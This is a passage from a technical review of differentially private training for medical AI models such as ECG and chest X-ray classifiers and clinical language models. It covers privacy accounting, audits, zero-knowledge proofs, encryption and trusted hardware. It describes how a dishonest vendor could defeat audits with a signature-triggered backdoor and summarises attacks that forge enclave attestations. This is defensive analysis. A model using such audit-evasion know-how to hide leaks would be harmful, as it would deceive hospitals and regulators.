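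The privacy budget is also hard to verify. The paper lists a noise scale of 1, batches of 512 and 200 passes over the training data. By the approximation in the previous section, those settings give a μ of about 3.2, or an ε of about 18 at δ = 0.00001. The approximation tends to understate the privacy loss when the noise is this low. Santos and colleagues must have used more noise or fewer passes to reach ε = 5, but they don't say which.

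They also cite an earlier study of ECGs from several hospitals, in which a network trained with differential privacy matched one trained without it only at an ε of 1,000 or more. The two results aren't directly comparable, but together they give little reason to expect high accuracy at a small patient-level ε without better methods or more patients.

### Starting from the right encoder

The best measurements of the cost come from chest X-rays. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained classifiers for the same five labels on each of five datasets, with 591,884 images in total. They compared five starting points: random weights, two encoders pretrained on photographs (ImageNet with labels and DINOv3 without), and two encoders pretrained on labelled chest X-rays, one with DP and one without. These are the average AUROCs over the five datasets:

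| Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 9 | No DP in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 52.1 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| Photographs (DINOv3) | 73.2 | 74.2 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained with DP | 77.2 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 84.4 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained without DP | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 87.1 |

The choice of pretrained encoder makes little difference without privacy, but at ε = 1 the best is more than 15 points ahead of the worst. Good pretraining leaves less to learn from the noisy gradients, which matters most when there is little data. On the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, the classifier pretrained on ImageNet fell from 88.5 to 59.4, while the one pretrained on chest X-rays fell only from 94.3 to 90.5.

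The comparison somewhat favours the chest X-ray encoders. They had been pretrained on the same five labels, so they could already classify them before private training began. A hospital that wants to detect a different disease would probably lose more accuracy. Models trained from random weights did badly even without DP, which suggests that the training settings suited them poorly.

Relaxing the privacy budget from ε = 1 to ε = 9 greatly reduces the noise, but it improved the best classifier by only 0.9 points. Removing DP entirely added another 4.1 points. Noise therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the remaining gap. The private runs also clipped gradients, omitted the random flips and rotations used in the ordinary runs, and, for this encoder, used half the learning rate.

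Training fewer weights also reduces the loss. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a developer freezes the network and trains a small set of added weights. At ε = 1, LoRA reduced the best classifier's loss from 3.8 points to 1.8 on one dataset and from 5.5 to 2.5 on another. DP adds noise to every weight being trained, so training fewer weights adds less noise in total.

Pretraining the chest X-ray encoder with differential privacy lowered performance by about 5 points when the fine-tuning was also private. The privately pretrained encoder still beat both photograph encoders on every dataset at ε = 1. Since all the guarantees in this study cover single images, patient-level guarantees would probably reduce performance more.

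The advantage of a matched encoder may also shrink at an unfamiliar hospital. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained classifiers at ε = 1 on four datasets and tested them on a fifth, from intensive care. The classifier pretrained on ImageNet scored 67.4, and the one pretrained on chest X-rays scored 66.2.

### Clinical text

Language models lose much more accuracy on clinical notes. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters to assign diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries. They used 44,778 training notes and compared three private methods. The privacy unit was one note, and the scores are F1:

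| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model directly with DP | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Train two larger models with DP, then train the small one to imitate them | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Train a generator with DP, then train the model on its synthetic notes | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Without DP, the model scored 0.52, so even the best private result is only 63% of the non-private score. Imitation does worst at ε = 2, probably because it must split the privacy budget between two larger models. Medical chatbots can have a similar problem. *PrivMedChat* must divide its budget among three training stages because each uses patients' conversations.

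A standard language score may not show what a private model has failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and then had it write articles on the same topics. On recent AI topics, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after fine-tuning without DP and 31.6% after fine-tuning at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% before fine-tuning, when it had never seen the articles.

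So at ε = 8 the model seems to have learned almost nothing about these topics, yet it still wrote full articles about them. On a set of science articles, a DP model often scored better than the ordinary model on perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, even though it made more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a private model learns a fact only if it appears several times in the training data. A hospital that privately fine-tunes a note-writing assistant should therefore check the assistant's statements against patients' records, especially statements about rare drugs and diseases.

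### DP from the start of pretraining

The small classifiers that Knolle and colleagues trained on HEEDB with differential privacy may be the closest thing to a privately pretrained ECG foundation model. ECGFounder also learned from diagnostic labels, on a collection of similar size, and its developers then offered the encoder for other tasks. Someone could reuse the encoder of a private HEEDB classifier in the same way, but Knolle and colleagues did not test this.

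*Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) trains a network with differential privacy across several clients to detect abnormal ECGs. The model performs only this task, and its privacy guarantee covers a single recording.

Masked reconstruction, which developers already use for ECG and PPG, suits differential privacy well. The network's error on one recording depends only on that recording, so each recording's gradient can be clipped separately. In contrastive learning, the error also depends on the other recordings in the batch, which makes it harder to limit one patient's influence.

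*ViP* (Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) showed that private masked reconstruction can work on photographs. *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (Sander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) achieved better results by training a network, DP-Cap, to write captions. For text, the best-known example is Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters and, according to *VaultGemma* (2025), was the largest open-weight language model trained with DP from the start.

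| Model | Pretraining data | Privacy unit | ε | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViP | 400 million web images | One image | 8 | 55.7% on ImageNet | Similar to AlexNet, a network from 2012 |
| DP-Cap | 233 million captioned images | One image and its caption | 8 | 65.8% on ImageNet | Previous best with DP: 56.5% |
| VaultGemma | 13 trillion tokens of text | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 39.1% on HellaSwag, 11.2% on TriviaQA | Gemma 3 1B without DP: 61.0% and 39.8% |

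VaultGemma performs roughly like GPT-2, a model from 2019. One of its largest drops is on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, which fits the finding that private models do poorly on facts that rarely recur. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so DP may not explain the whole gap between the two models.

VaultGemma's guarantee also covers only one record at a time. A document could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record, so a repeated document has weaker protection. A person who wrote many documents has weaker protection still.

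### What could two million patients support?

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how the best model size depends on the privacy budget, the computing power and the number of people in the data. They trained masked language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and used a privacy accountant to predict results for other privacy budgets and dataset sizes.

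More computing power keeps improving a model under ordinary training, but under DP it eventually stops helping unless the developer also adds data from more people or accepts weaker privacy (a larger ε). With data from 100 million people at ε = 1, the improvement levelled off at a model with 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues also estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from a billion people at an ε of about 10.

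Both examples have about one parameter per person. On that basis, the 1.8 million patients in HEEDB would support a model with about 2 million parameters. ECGFounder is about fifteen times larger. Extra recordings from the same patients wouldn't raise the 2-million estimate much.

A comparison of the noise also suggests that ECG pretraining would be difficult. In the previous section's approximation, the noise in each number of the average gradient, as a fraction of the clipping limit, is

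√T / (Nμ).

For the ECG model, with 1.8 million patients, 10,000 steps and a μ of 1.4 (ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁷), the ratio of noise scale to batch size is about 0.00004. For VaultGemma, it is about 0.0000012. The ECG model would therefore train with over 30 times as much noise, despite a looser privacy budget and a tenth as many steps. VaultGemma needs less noise because its corpus is much larger, with about 13 billion protected sequences.

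These estimates are crude because the scaling laws come from text and 2 million parameters is below the smallest model tested. An ECG encoder may also have less to learn than a language model. The one-parameter rule describes the most efficient use of computing power, and larger models can still work. For example, the private chest X-ray encoder has 49.5 million parameters and was trained on only 153,255 images, yet it was more useful for private fine-tuning than encoders trained on photographs.

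Using a small model might not reduce accuracy much, since some existing EEG and ECG models perform well and are not much larger. A sensible first experiment would be to pretrain a model with a few million parameters on all of HEEDB with patient-level DP, then test its embeddings at other hospitals.

### Who loses the most accuracy?

DP tends to reduce accuracy more for small patient groups, because they contribute fewer gradients while the noise stays the same. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 ECGs and both the clipping limit and the noise scale are 1. The noise in any one direction is then typically about 1. If 300 of the ECGs show atrial fibrillation, their gradients can sum to at most 300 in the direction that improves its detection, while the gradients from three ECGs with a rare rhythm can sum to at most 3 in the direction that improves detection of that rhythm.

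Some of this loss is unavoidable. If only one patient in the training data has a condition, a model that clearly learned to recognise it would reveal that the patient was in the data. The membership study in *Nature* found the highest privacy risks in groups scarce in the training data, so DP may reduce accuracy most for the patients who most need its protection.

Santos and colleagues saw this in heartbeat classification. On a second dataset, their private network detected normal beats almost as well as the non-private one at ε = 0.5 and above, but it missed many beats in a class combining the three rarest types at every privacy budget they tested.

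In the chest X-ray study, the worst-performing group was usually patients aged 70 or over. With DINOv3, going from ordinary training to ε = 1 lowered performance by 15.6 points for the worst group and 12.5 points for patients overall. With the best chest X-ray encoder, the losses were 5.9 and 5.1 points, but with ImageNet both were about 18 points.

The best-supported remedy so far is to start training from better weights. At ε = 1, the worst group's AUROC averaged 78.2 when training started from the ordinary chest X-ray encoder and 61.3 when it started from ImageNet weights. Regulators and hospitals should look at the worst group's AUROC as well as the gap between groups, because a model that is bad for everyone can have a very small gap. In the study, models trained from random weights had the smallest age gap, but their AUROCs were near 50 in every group.

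Santos and colleagues tried to improve the classification of rare heartbeats with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. They argue that this makes the gradients of rare beats strong enough to remain useful after clipping and noise. But clipping limits every gradient to the same maximum length, so focal loss can't raise a rare beat's influence beyond that. It could still help by shrinking the gradients of easy, common beats. Their experiments compare whole networks and don't isolate the effect of focal loss.

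Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies and found that only a small minority examined subgroups or measured fairness.

### Is a large epsilon worth having?

Some researchers argue that even a weak formal guarantee can be useful, because real attackers know much less than the worst-case attacker assumed in the proof. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Knolle and colleagues, who used patient-level DP on HEEDB and found no significant trace of memorisation at any budget up to ε = 1,000, even in the ECGs used for training. But training a small network on one ECG per patient limits memorisation even without DP, and traces did remain in the smaller collection at ε = 1,000.

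Dufour and Duncan found that membership attacks did no better than chance at ε = 2, 4 or 6, and concluded that the presence of noise matters more than the exact budget in this range. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because the attack's AUC was only 0.57 against the model without DP, so there was little leakage to detect. An average AUC is also a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed patients.

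A large ε does have a formal meaning for some attacks. McKenna and colleagues note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, but they cite studies in which even larger values stopped attackers from reconstructing training data. The definition of DP helps explain the difference. Under DP, a model can multiply an attacker's chance of success by at most e^ε, plus δ, and for ε = 1,000 that factor is about 10^434.

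Suppose reconstructing an ECG exactly means guessing 600 unpredictable digits. An attacker without the model succeeds with probability 10^−600. Under the privacy guarantee, access to the model can multiply that probability by up to 10^434, giving at most 10^−166 plus δ, so the attack remains hopeless apart from the small allowance for δ. But an attacker can guess whether a patient was in the training data correctly half the time, and multiplying one half by 10^434 gives a bound far above 1, which rules nothing out. The chance of guessing an approximate copy of an ECG is somewhere in between, because heartbeats repeat and the attacker may have another recording from the same patient.

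The practical case for a large ε also depends on how much accuracy it preserves. For the best chest X-ray classifier, accuracy was less than a point lower at ε = 1 than at ε = 9, so a hospital might as well choose the stronger guarantee of ε = 1. With the ImageNet encoder, the difference was almost six points, so a hospital without a suitable medical encoder has a harder choice.

An ε of about 8 can still give a useful privacy guarantee if the vendor publishes the full privacy curve and the unit of privacy is the patient. At ε = 1,000, DP may well make attacks harder, but a vendor should describe it as a security measure, not as proof that nobody can tell who was in the training data.

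## How can an outsider check a privacy promise?

A vendor can promise that it trained its model privately, so that the model reveals little about any patient in the training data. It can also promise that nobody reads a new patient's recording when a hospital sends it for analysis. A vendor could keep one promise while breaking the other, so a hospital or regulator has to check them separately.

Cryptographers can now prove that training was private, but the largest such proof covers a network with 11 million parameters, about a third as many as ECGFounder has. Protected processors are meant to keep recordings private while a model analyzes them. They can run large models with little delay, but researchers have repeatedly broken their security since 2025. Encryption that doesn't rely on special hardware is far slower.

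### Redoing the vendor's arithmetic

The easiest way to check private training is to recalculate ε from the noise scale, the sampling rate and the number of steps. This can expose a mistake without access to the model. For the heartbeat study by Santos and colleagues, the published settings give an ε of about 18, although the study reported 5.

But a vendor may not have used the settings it published. It has a motive to add less noise, because that makes the model more accurate, and it can also make an honest mistake. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system uploaded data with the protection switched off. Recalculating ε would not have revealed this.

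### Privacy audits

An audit tests the claim by attacking the model. The auditor invents a test ECG and has the vendor train many models, half of them with the test ECG in the training data. The auditor then uses a membership inference attack to guess which models trained on it. Rearranging the DP limit on the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) gives a lower limit on ε:

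ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose the vendor claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ. The auditor attacks 1,000 models trained with the test ECG and 1,000 trained without it, and the attack flags 300 of the first group and 20 of the second. The ratio is 15, which suggests an ε of at least 2.7. Some of that difference could be chance, so auditors put confidence limits on both rates, commonly with the Clopper–Pearson method that *UniAud* (2025) describes. With 95% confidence overall, the TPR is at least 27.2% and the FPR at most 3.1%, so ε is at least about 2.2 and the vendor's claim is false.

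If the vendor had claimed ε = 4, the same result would be consistent with the claim but would not confirm it, because a better attack might have shown that ε was at least 5. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit that measured 1.6 for training with a theoretical limit of 8. The true value could be anywhere in between.

The number of models also limits what an audit can show. Even an attack that made no mistakes on these 2,000 models would prove only that ε is at least 5.6. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind.

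Audits have caught real errors. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited an open-source program for private deep learning and found, with 99.99999999% confidence, that it did not meet its claimed guarantee.

### Auditing a single training run

Few vendors would train thousands of models for an auditor. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) shows how to audit a single model using many test records. The auditor might prepare 1,000 test ECGs and flip a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which ECGs went in and can skip the unclear cases.

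If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, at most 73% of the guesses can be right on average, since e/(1 + e) is 0.73. If the auditor gets 170 of 200 guesses right, ε is at least 1.4 with 95% confidence. To test a patient-level claim, the auditor would insert whole invented patients, each with several recordings.

Auditing with a single training run takes much less computation than auditing with many, but it can give a weaker result. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that repeated training can eventually reveal the true ε if the auditor picks the right pair of datasets, whereas the estimate from a single-run audit may stay below it. *Are Normalizing Flows the Key to Unlocking the Exponential Mechanism?* (2023) tried the single-run method on three kinds of training, one of which had no privacy protection. The results were unhelpful for all three, so a vendor that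 added no noise might still pass the audit.

A dishonest vendor can also defeat any audit in which the auditor only submits data and inspects the resulting models. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove this with a hidden trigger. The vendor's program leaks data that contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce, and trains privately on all other data. The auditor can't forge a signature, so the program behaves like a private one in every test the auditor can run.

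### Proving that the training was private

A zero-knowledge proof lets a vendor show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. Shamsabadi and colleagues were the first to apply such proofs to DP-SGD. The vendor first commits to its training data, and after that it can't change a record without the auditor noticing. The auditor learns nothing about the records.

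The noise needs more care. A vendor that chose its own could pick unusually small values or repeat the training until it got an accurate model. An auditor who knew the noise could subtract it and learn about the patients. So they generate it together:

1. The vendor commits to a secret random string of bits, k.
2. The auditor sends back another random string, r.
3. The vendor combines them into a seed, s, which has a 1 wherever k and r differ and a 0 elsewhere.
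4. A fixed formula turns s into Gaussian noise.

If k is 1011 and r is 0110, the seed is 1101. The vendor fixed k before seeing r, so it can't control the seed, and the auditor never sees k, so the noise stays secret. The vendor then proves that at every step it computed the gradients from the committed data, clipped them, added noise generated from this seed and updated the weights correctly.

Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that a linear classifier was trained privately on features from a frozen image encoder. The classifier reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.18 after four hours of proving, and 91% at ε = 0.55 after 100 hours. A hospital could use the same approach for a classifier on top of a frozen ECG encoder.

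This proof has a small gap because the program shuffles the records instead of drawing each one independently. Shamsabadi and colleagues say that independent draws would add negligible overhead.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to whole neural networks. The largest was ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million parameters. On one processor core, producing the proof took about 8.4 seconds each time the training used an image, or 7.4 hours for 100 small batches. The proof is about four kilobytes, and anyone can check it in milliseconds.

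Proving time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. At that rate, proofs for the 1.9-million-parameter ECG network that Knolle and colleagues trained on 1.8 million patients would take about 1.4 seconds per ECG on a single core, or a month for one pass over the data. That seems feasible with enough processors. For ECGFounder, one pass would take more than a year on a single core.

*VeriDP* also avoids needing a live auditor by calculating r from the vendor's own commitment to k. This seems to weaken the protection against biased noise, because a vendor could privately try many values of k and keep the one it liked best.

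### Cheaper proofs for simple classifiers

Proving every training step takes most of the computation. Bell and colleagues found a way to avoid this for convex models, where training can't get stuck in a false minimum. A linear classifier on a frozen encoder is usually convex.

The method adds a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far, so one record can shift the best weights only slightly. The vendor finds those weights by any method, then proves that the gradient there is close to zero and that it added enough noise to hide the shift. It repeats this on successively smaller parts of the data. Proving that a solution is good takes less work than proving every step of the search for it. On a problem the size of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier approach.

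### What a training proof leaves unchecked

The proof covers the computation, but an auditor still has to calculate ε from the proved settings, and the theory behind that calculation must be right. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) presents a corrected privacy analysis of DP-SGD, a training method that Google and Meta have both used.

The proof also doesn't show whose records the vendor committed to. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated records of one person weaken the real guarantee even though the proof remains valid. For ECGs, a regulator would need separate evidence that the vendor had linked each patient's recordings correctly.

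Proofs of ordinary training exist for much larger models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), lists proofs of fine-tuning for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, where each step takes two to four minutes to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and ties each proof to the origin of the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor, without proving the training steps. This took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. None of these methods proves that the vendor clipped each patient's gradient and added noise.

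### Certified deletion

The patient with palpitations may later ask the hospital to delete the ECG, but removing it from the archive does not remove its influence on the model. Certified deletion aims to produce a model that is almost indistinguishable, in the sense of the (ε, δ) inequality, from one trained without that patient.

The direct method is to retrain on the remaining patients and prove that the new training data omits the ECG. This takes a lot of compute for a large encoder but a reasonable amount for a small classifier, and Bell and colleagues say their less compute-intensive proofs also work for approximate deletion. If the original training used patient-level DP, the existing model already meets the standard for approximate deletion for one patient, with the same ε and δ. The guarantee weakens as more patients ask for deletion. It also can't remove the ECG's influence from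 old copies of the weights that others have kept.

### Homomorphic encryption

Suppose the hospital sends the patient's ECG to the vendor's server for analysis. Ordinary encryption protects the ECG on the way, but the server has to decrypt it before running the model, so a product can use encryption and still let the vendor see the ECG. For example, *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (2026) describes a system that protects ECGs in storage and transit and calculates some statistics, such as averages, on encrypted data, but its list of protected data doesn't include ECGs during arrhythmia detection.

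With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts all 60,000 ECG readings with a key that it never shares. The vendor's server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers using the model's weights, which the hospital never sees, and produces an encrypted score for each diagnosis. Only the hospital can decrypt the readings and the scores.

The common schemes for computing on encrypted data can only add and multiply, so developers replace functions such as ReLU and softmax with polynomials. Deep networks also require long chains of multiplications, which need larger ciphertexts that are slower to process. *Faster CryptoNets* (2018) reported that encrypted networks needed minutes or hours per example.

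Small classifiers are now much faster. *A Pervasive, Efficient and Private Future* (2024) classified an encrypted ECG sample in 12.18 seconds on a desktop computer, with accuracy at most 0.8% lower than without encryption. But the task had only two classes, and according to *GuardML* (2024), which uses the same ECG method, each reading is rounded to one of 16 levels. If a recording spans two millivolts, each level is about 0.13 millivolts wide, so rounding could hide the slight ST elevation that indicates a heart attack.

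Researchers have also run encrypted EEG classifiers for seizures, depression, dyslexia and emotion, according to *TopoCryptoEEG* (2026). Encryption itself often reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a simple classifier performed about as well with encryption as without it, but encryption made it around 1,000 times slower.

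A related method, functional encryption, gives the server a key that reveals only one weighted sum of the readings. *Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption* (2025) used it for a linear classifier on ECG samples of 188 numbers. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, encryption took 0.3 seconds and decryption took one second.

Transformers take much longer. In *THOR* (2024), Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, in 10.4 minutes on one GPU with comparable accuracy. An ECG encoder of similar size might be fast enough for a routine report, but not for a bedside monitor.

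*PRICE* (2026) computes image features on the user's device and sends them encrypted to a server, so only the last step, classification, runs on encrypted data. Accuracy was identical with and without encryption on all five datasets, including one with 1,000 classes. A hospital could likewise run a public ECG encoder itself and send an encrypted embedding to the vendor's secret classifier.

If the vendor will share the classifier too, the hospital can run everything locally and needs no special encryption. Most physiological encoders are small enough for this. In that case, the main reason to use homomorphic encryption is to protect the vendor's weights, not the patient's ECG.

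### Secure multiparty computation

The hospital can also split the ECG between two or more servers instead of encrypting it, so that no server can read it alone. Suppose a reading is 312 and all arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. The hospital picks a random number, 847, for the first server and sends 465 to the second, because 847 + 465 = 1,312, which ends in 312. Each server receives what looks like a random number.

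To multiply the reading by a weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share, again keeping only the last three digits. The first gets 541 and the second gets 395, which add up to 936, or 3 × 312. To add two secret values, each server likewise adds its own shares. Nonlinear functions and multiplication by a secret weight require the servers to exchange messages, so the network connection often limits the speed.

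Secure multiparty computation has run larger models than homomorphic encryption has. *PUMA* (2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, in about five minutes per token. An ECG encoder is hundreds of times smaller, so its delay may be acceptable.

The protection fails if the servers pool their shares. Two servers owned by the same vendor give the patient almost no protection, so different organisations should run them. As with homomorphic encryption, the basic method also doesn't show that the servers used the right model.

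### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Before sending the ECG, the hospital asks for an attestation, a statement signed by the chip, with a fingerprint of the program loaded in the enclave. If the fingerprint matches the approved program, the hospital sends the ECG encrypted so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The model then runs at close to normal speed because it works on decrypted data inside the enclave.

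Recent GPUs offer similar protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the system encrypts the connections between the processor and the GPUs, and that the GPU releases its keys only after the attestation checks succeed. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that the overhead on NVIDIA's earlier Hopper GPUs stayed below about 7% for most typical language-model queries. Most of the delay came from moving data, so the overhead should be small for an ECG of about 120 kilobytes.

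Enclaves can also supervise private training. Ge and colleagues let ordinary GPUs compute and clip the gradients, while an enclave generates the noise, updates the model and rechecks randomly chosen steps. On language-model tasks, this added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time, whereas training entirely inside the enclave took 8 to 9.2 times as long.

Random checks catch frequent cheating. If the enclave rechecked one step in ten, a vendor that cheated on 50 steps would go undetected with probability 0.9^50, about 0.5%. A vendor that cheated on only a few might well go undetected. Ge and colleagues found no measurable extra leakage from fewer than 50 dishonest steps in the attacks they tried, but they don't claim to have covered every attack.

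### Attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device between a server's memory and its socket to record encrypted traffic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains the weakness behind both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, an attack from a few weeks earlier. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so patterns in the encrypted data can reveal secrets.

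TEE.fail extracted the keys that chips use to sign attestations, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with such a key can run a model with no protection while the hospital still receives a valid attestation. The attack also affects protected GPUs, because they depend on the main processor. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

Newer attacks don't need to read the memory. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a cheap device that discards some data on its way to memory, so the processor later reads an old value. Memory encryption doesn't detect this, because the old value still decrypts correctly. They used this method to forge attestations on Intel's system. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) described two more attacks that let a dishonest cloud operator read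 protected machines built on AMD processors. One can also forge attestations.

A simpler problem is that attestation identifies the software but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

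Many of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which is difficult to get in a guarded data centre. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about large models, excludes physical attacks from its security claims. That exclusion may be reasonable if an independent cloud company hosts the server, but it makes little sense if the vendor keeps the server in its own building, since the hospital wanted protection from the vendor.

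### Proving which model gave the answer

A vendor might get a model approved and then run a cheaper one. Zero-knowledge proofs let an outsider detect this without seeing the weights. Luck and colleagues describe how an auditor can sign a commitment to the approved model. The vendor then attaches a proof to each answer, showing that the committed weights produced it from the patient's ECG.

These proofs have improved quickly for language models. The times below come from different hardware and settings, so they are only a rough guide:

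| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token | Xia and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 388 seconds per run | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) |
| Llama 2 | 13B | 803 seconds per run | *DiFR* (2025) |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.019 seconds per token | Xia and colleagues, from a company's blog |

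An ECG classifier gives one answer per recording, so the proof needs to cover only one run. Another system took 21.8 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2 on an ordinary server. ECGFounder has a quarter as many parameters but a longer input, so a proof might take about as long. Checking a proof is much faster and took 2.36 seconds for the seven-billion-parameter model.

The proof applies to a version of the model with rounded weights, because proof systems work with whole numbers or fixed decimals. A regulator should therefore test and approve that version. The vendor still sees the ECG, since it needs the readings to run the model and build the proof.

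*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that checks a random sample of the values inside the network. The check takes milliseconds but assumes that different models produce distinguishable internal values.

### Encryption does not stop a model from leaking

An encrypted service returns the same answers as an ordinary one, so an attacker can still run a membership inference attack by submitting a copy of an earlier patient's ECG. The vendor may find the attack harder to notice because it can't read the queries.

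The same applies to the weights. A vendor could train a model inside a perfect enclave and then publish weights that reveal who was in the training data, a leak that only private training limits.

| Technique | What it establishes | Whom one must still trust | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy audit | ε is at least a certain value | The vendor, about any leak the attack missed | No fixed limit |
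| Zero-knowledge proof of DP-SGD | The vendor clipped and added noise as stated | Whoever assembled the data and linked each patient's records | 11.2 million parameters |
| Homomorphic encryption | The vendor can't read the ECG or the answer | The vendor, to run the right model | 110 million parameters |
| Secure multiparty computation | No single server can read the ECG | The servers' owners, not to collude | 7 billion parameters |
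| Trusted execution environment | The approved program ran and kept the ECG private | The chip maker and anyone who can reach the machine | Large language models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The approved weights produced the answer | The vendor, to keep the ECG private | 31 billion parameters |

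## Can one model carry both guarantees?

Researchers have shown with small image classifiers that one model can carry both a robustness certificate and a privacy guarantee. The two guarantees use the same mathematics but need separate noise, added to the input recording for robustness and during training for privacy.

### One inequality, two uses

The differential privacy (DP) inequality limits the effect of changing one record in any database. The database can be a single ECG, with its 60,000 readings as the records. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues used this idea in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) to produce the first robustness certificates for large image networks.

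Suppose a classifier adds enough noise to an ECG that its output satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for every change up to length L. Let p be an answer's average score over the noise. Such a change can lower the winner's score to no less than (p − δ)/e^ε, and raise a rival's to no more than e^ε × p + δ. The answer is therefore stable if

p_AF > e^(2ε) × p_j + (1 + e^ε) × δ for every other answer j.

For example, take ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, with average scores of 0.80 for atrial fibrillation and 0.20 for atrial flutter. After the worst permitted change, atrial fibrillation still scores at least 0.45 and flutter at most 0.38.

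With noise of σ = 0.25, the best choice of ε and δ certifies changes up to a length of about 0.06 for these scores. The smoothing formula that Cohen and colleagues published a year later gives 0.21 for the same noise if the scores are vote shares. The older proof is looser because it uses a single pair of ε and δ instead of the full privacy curve.

Lecuyer and colleagues certified 59% accuracy on ImageNet photographs for changes shorter than 0.09. They did this by putting a small noisy network in front of an existing classifier, which reduced its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 77.5% to 68.3%.

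They also point out that their method gives the training data no privacy, and that private training doesn't necessarily produce a robust model. For example, a program that ignores its training data and always returns the same network is perfectly private, but that network might change its answer when one ECG reading changes by a microvolt. A network that answers "atrial fibrillation" for every ECG is perfectly robust, even though its unused weights could contain a copy of a patient's recording.

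### Training for both

In principle, a hospital can train a classifier with DP-SGD and then smooth it. Smoothing uses none of the privacy budget because it is post-processing. But smoothing usually requires training on noisy copies of the data. Each copy of a patient's record contains that patient's data, so clipping the copies' gradients separately would give the patient more influence on the model.

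Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, solve this by averaging the gradients of an image and its noisy copies before clipping. The image then has the same maximum influence as in standard DP-SGD, and ε stays the same. They trained image classifiers at ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, with each image as the privacy unit. The table gives ordinary accuracy, followed by certified accuracy at radius 0.25 with smoothing noise of 0.25:

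| Training | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 99.1%, 83.6% | 89.3%, 55.5% | 94.8%, 9.5% |
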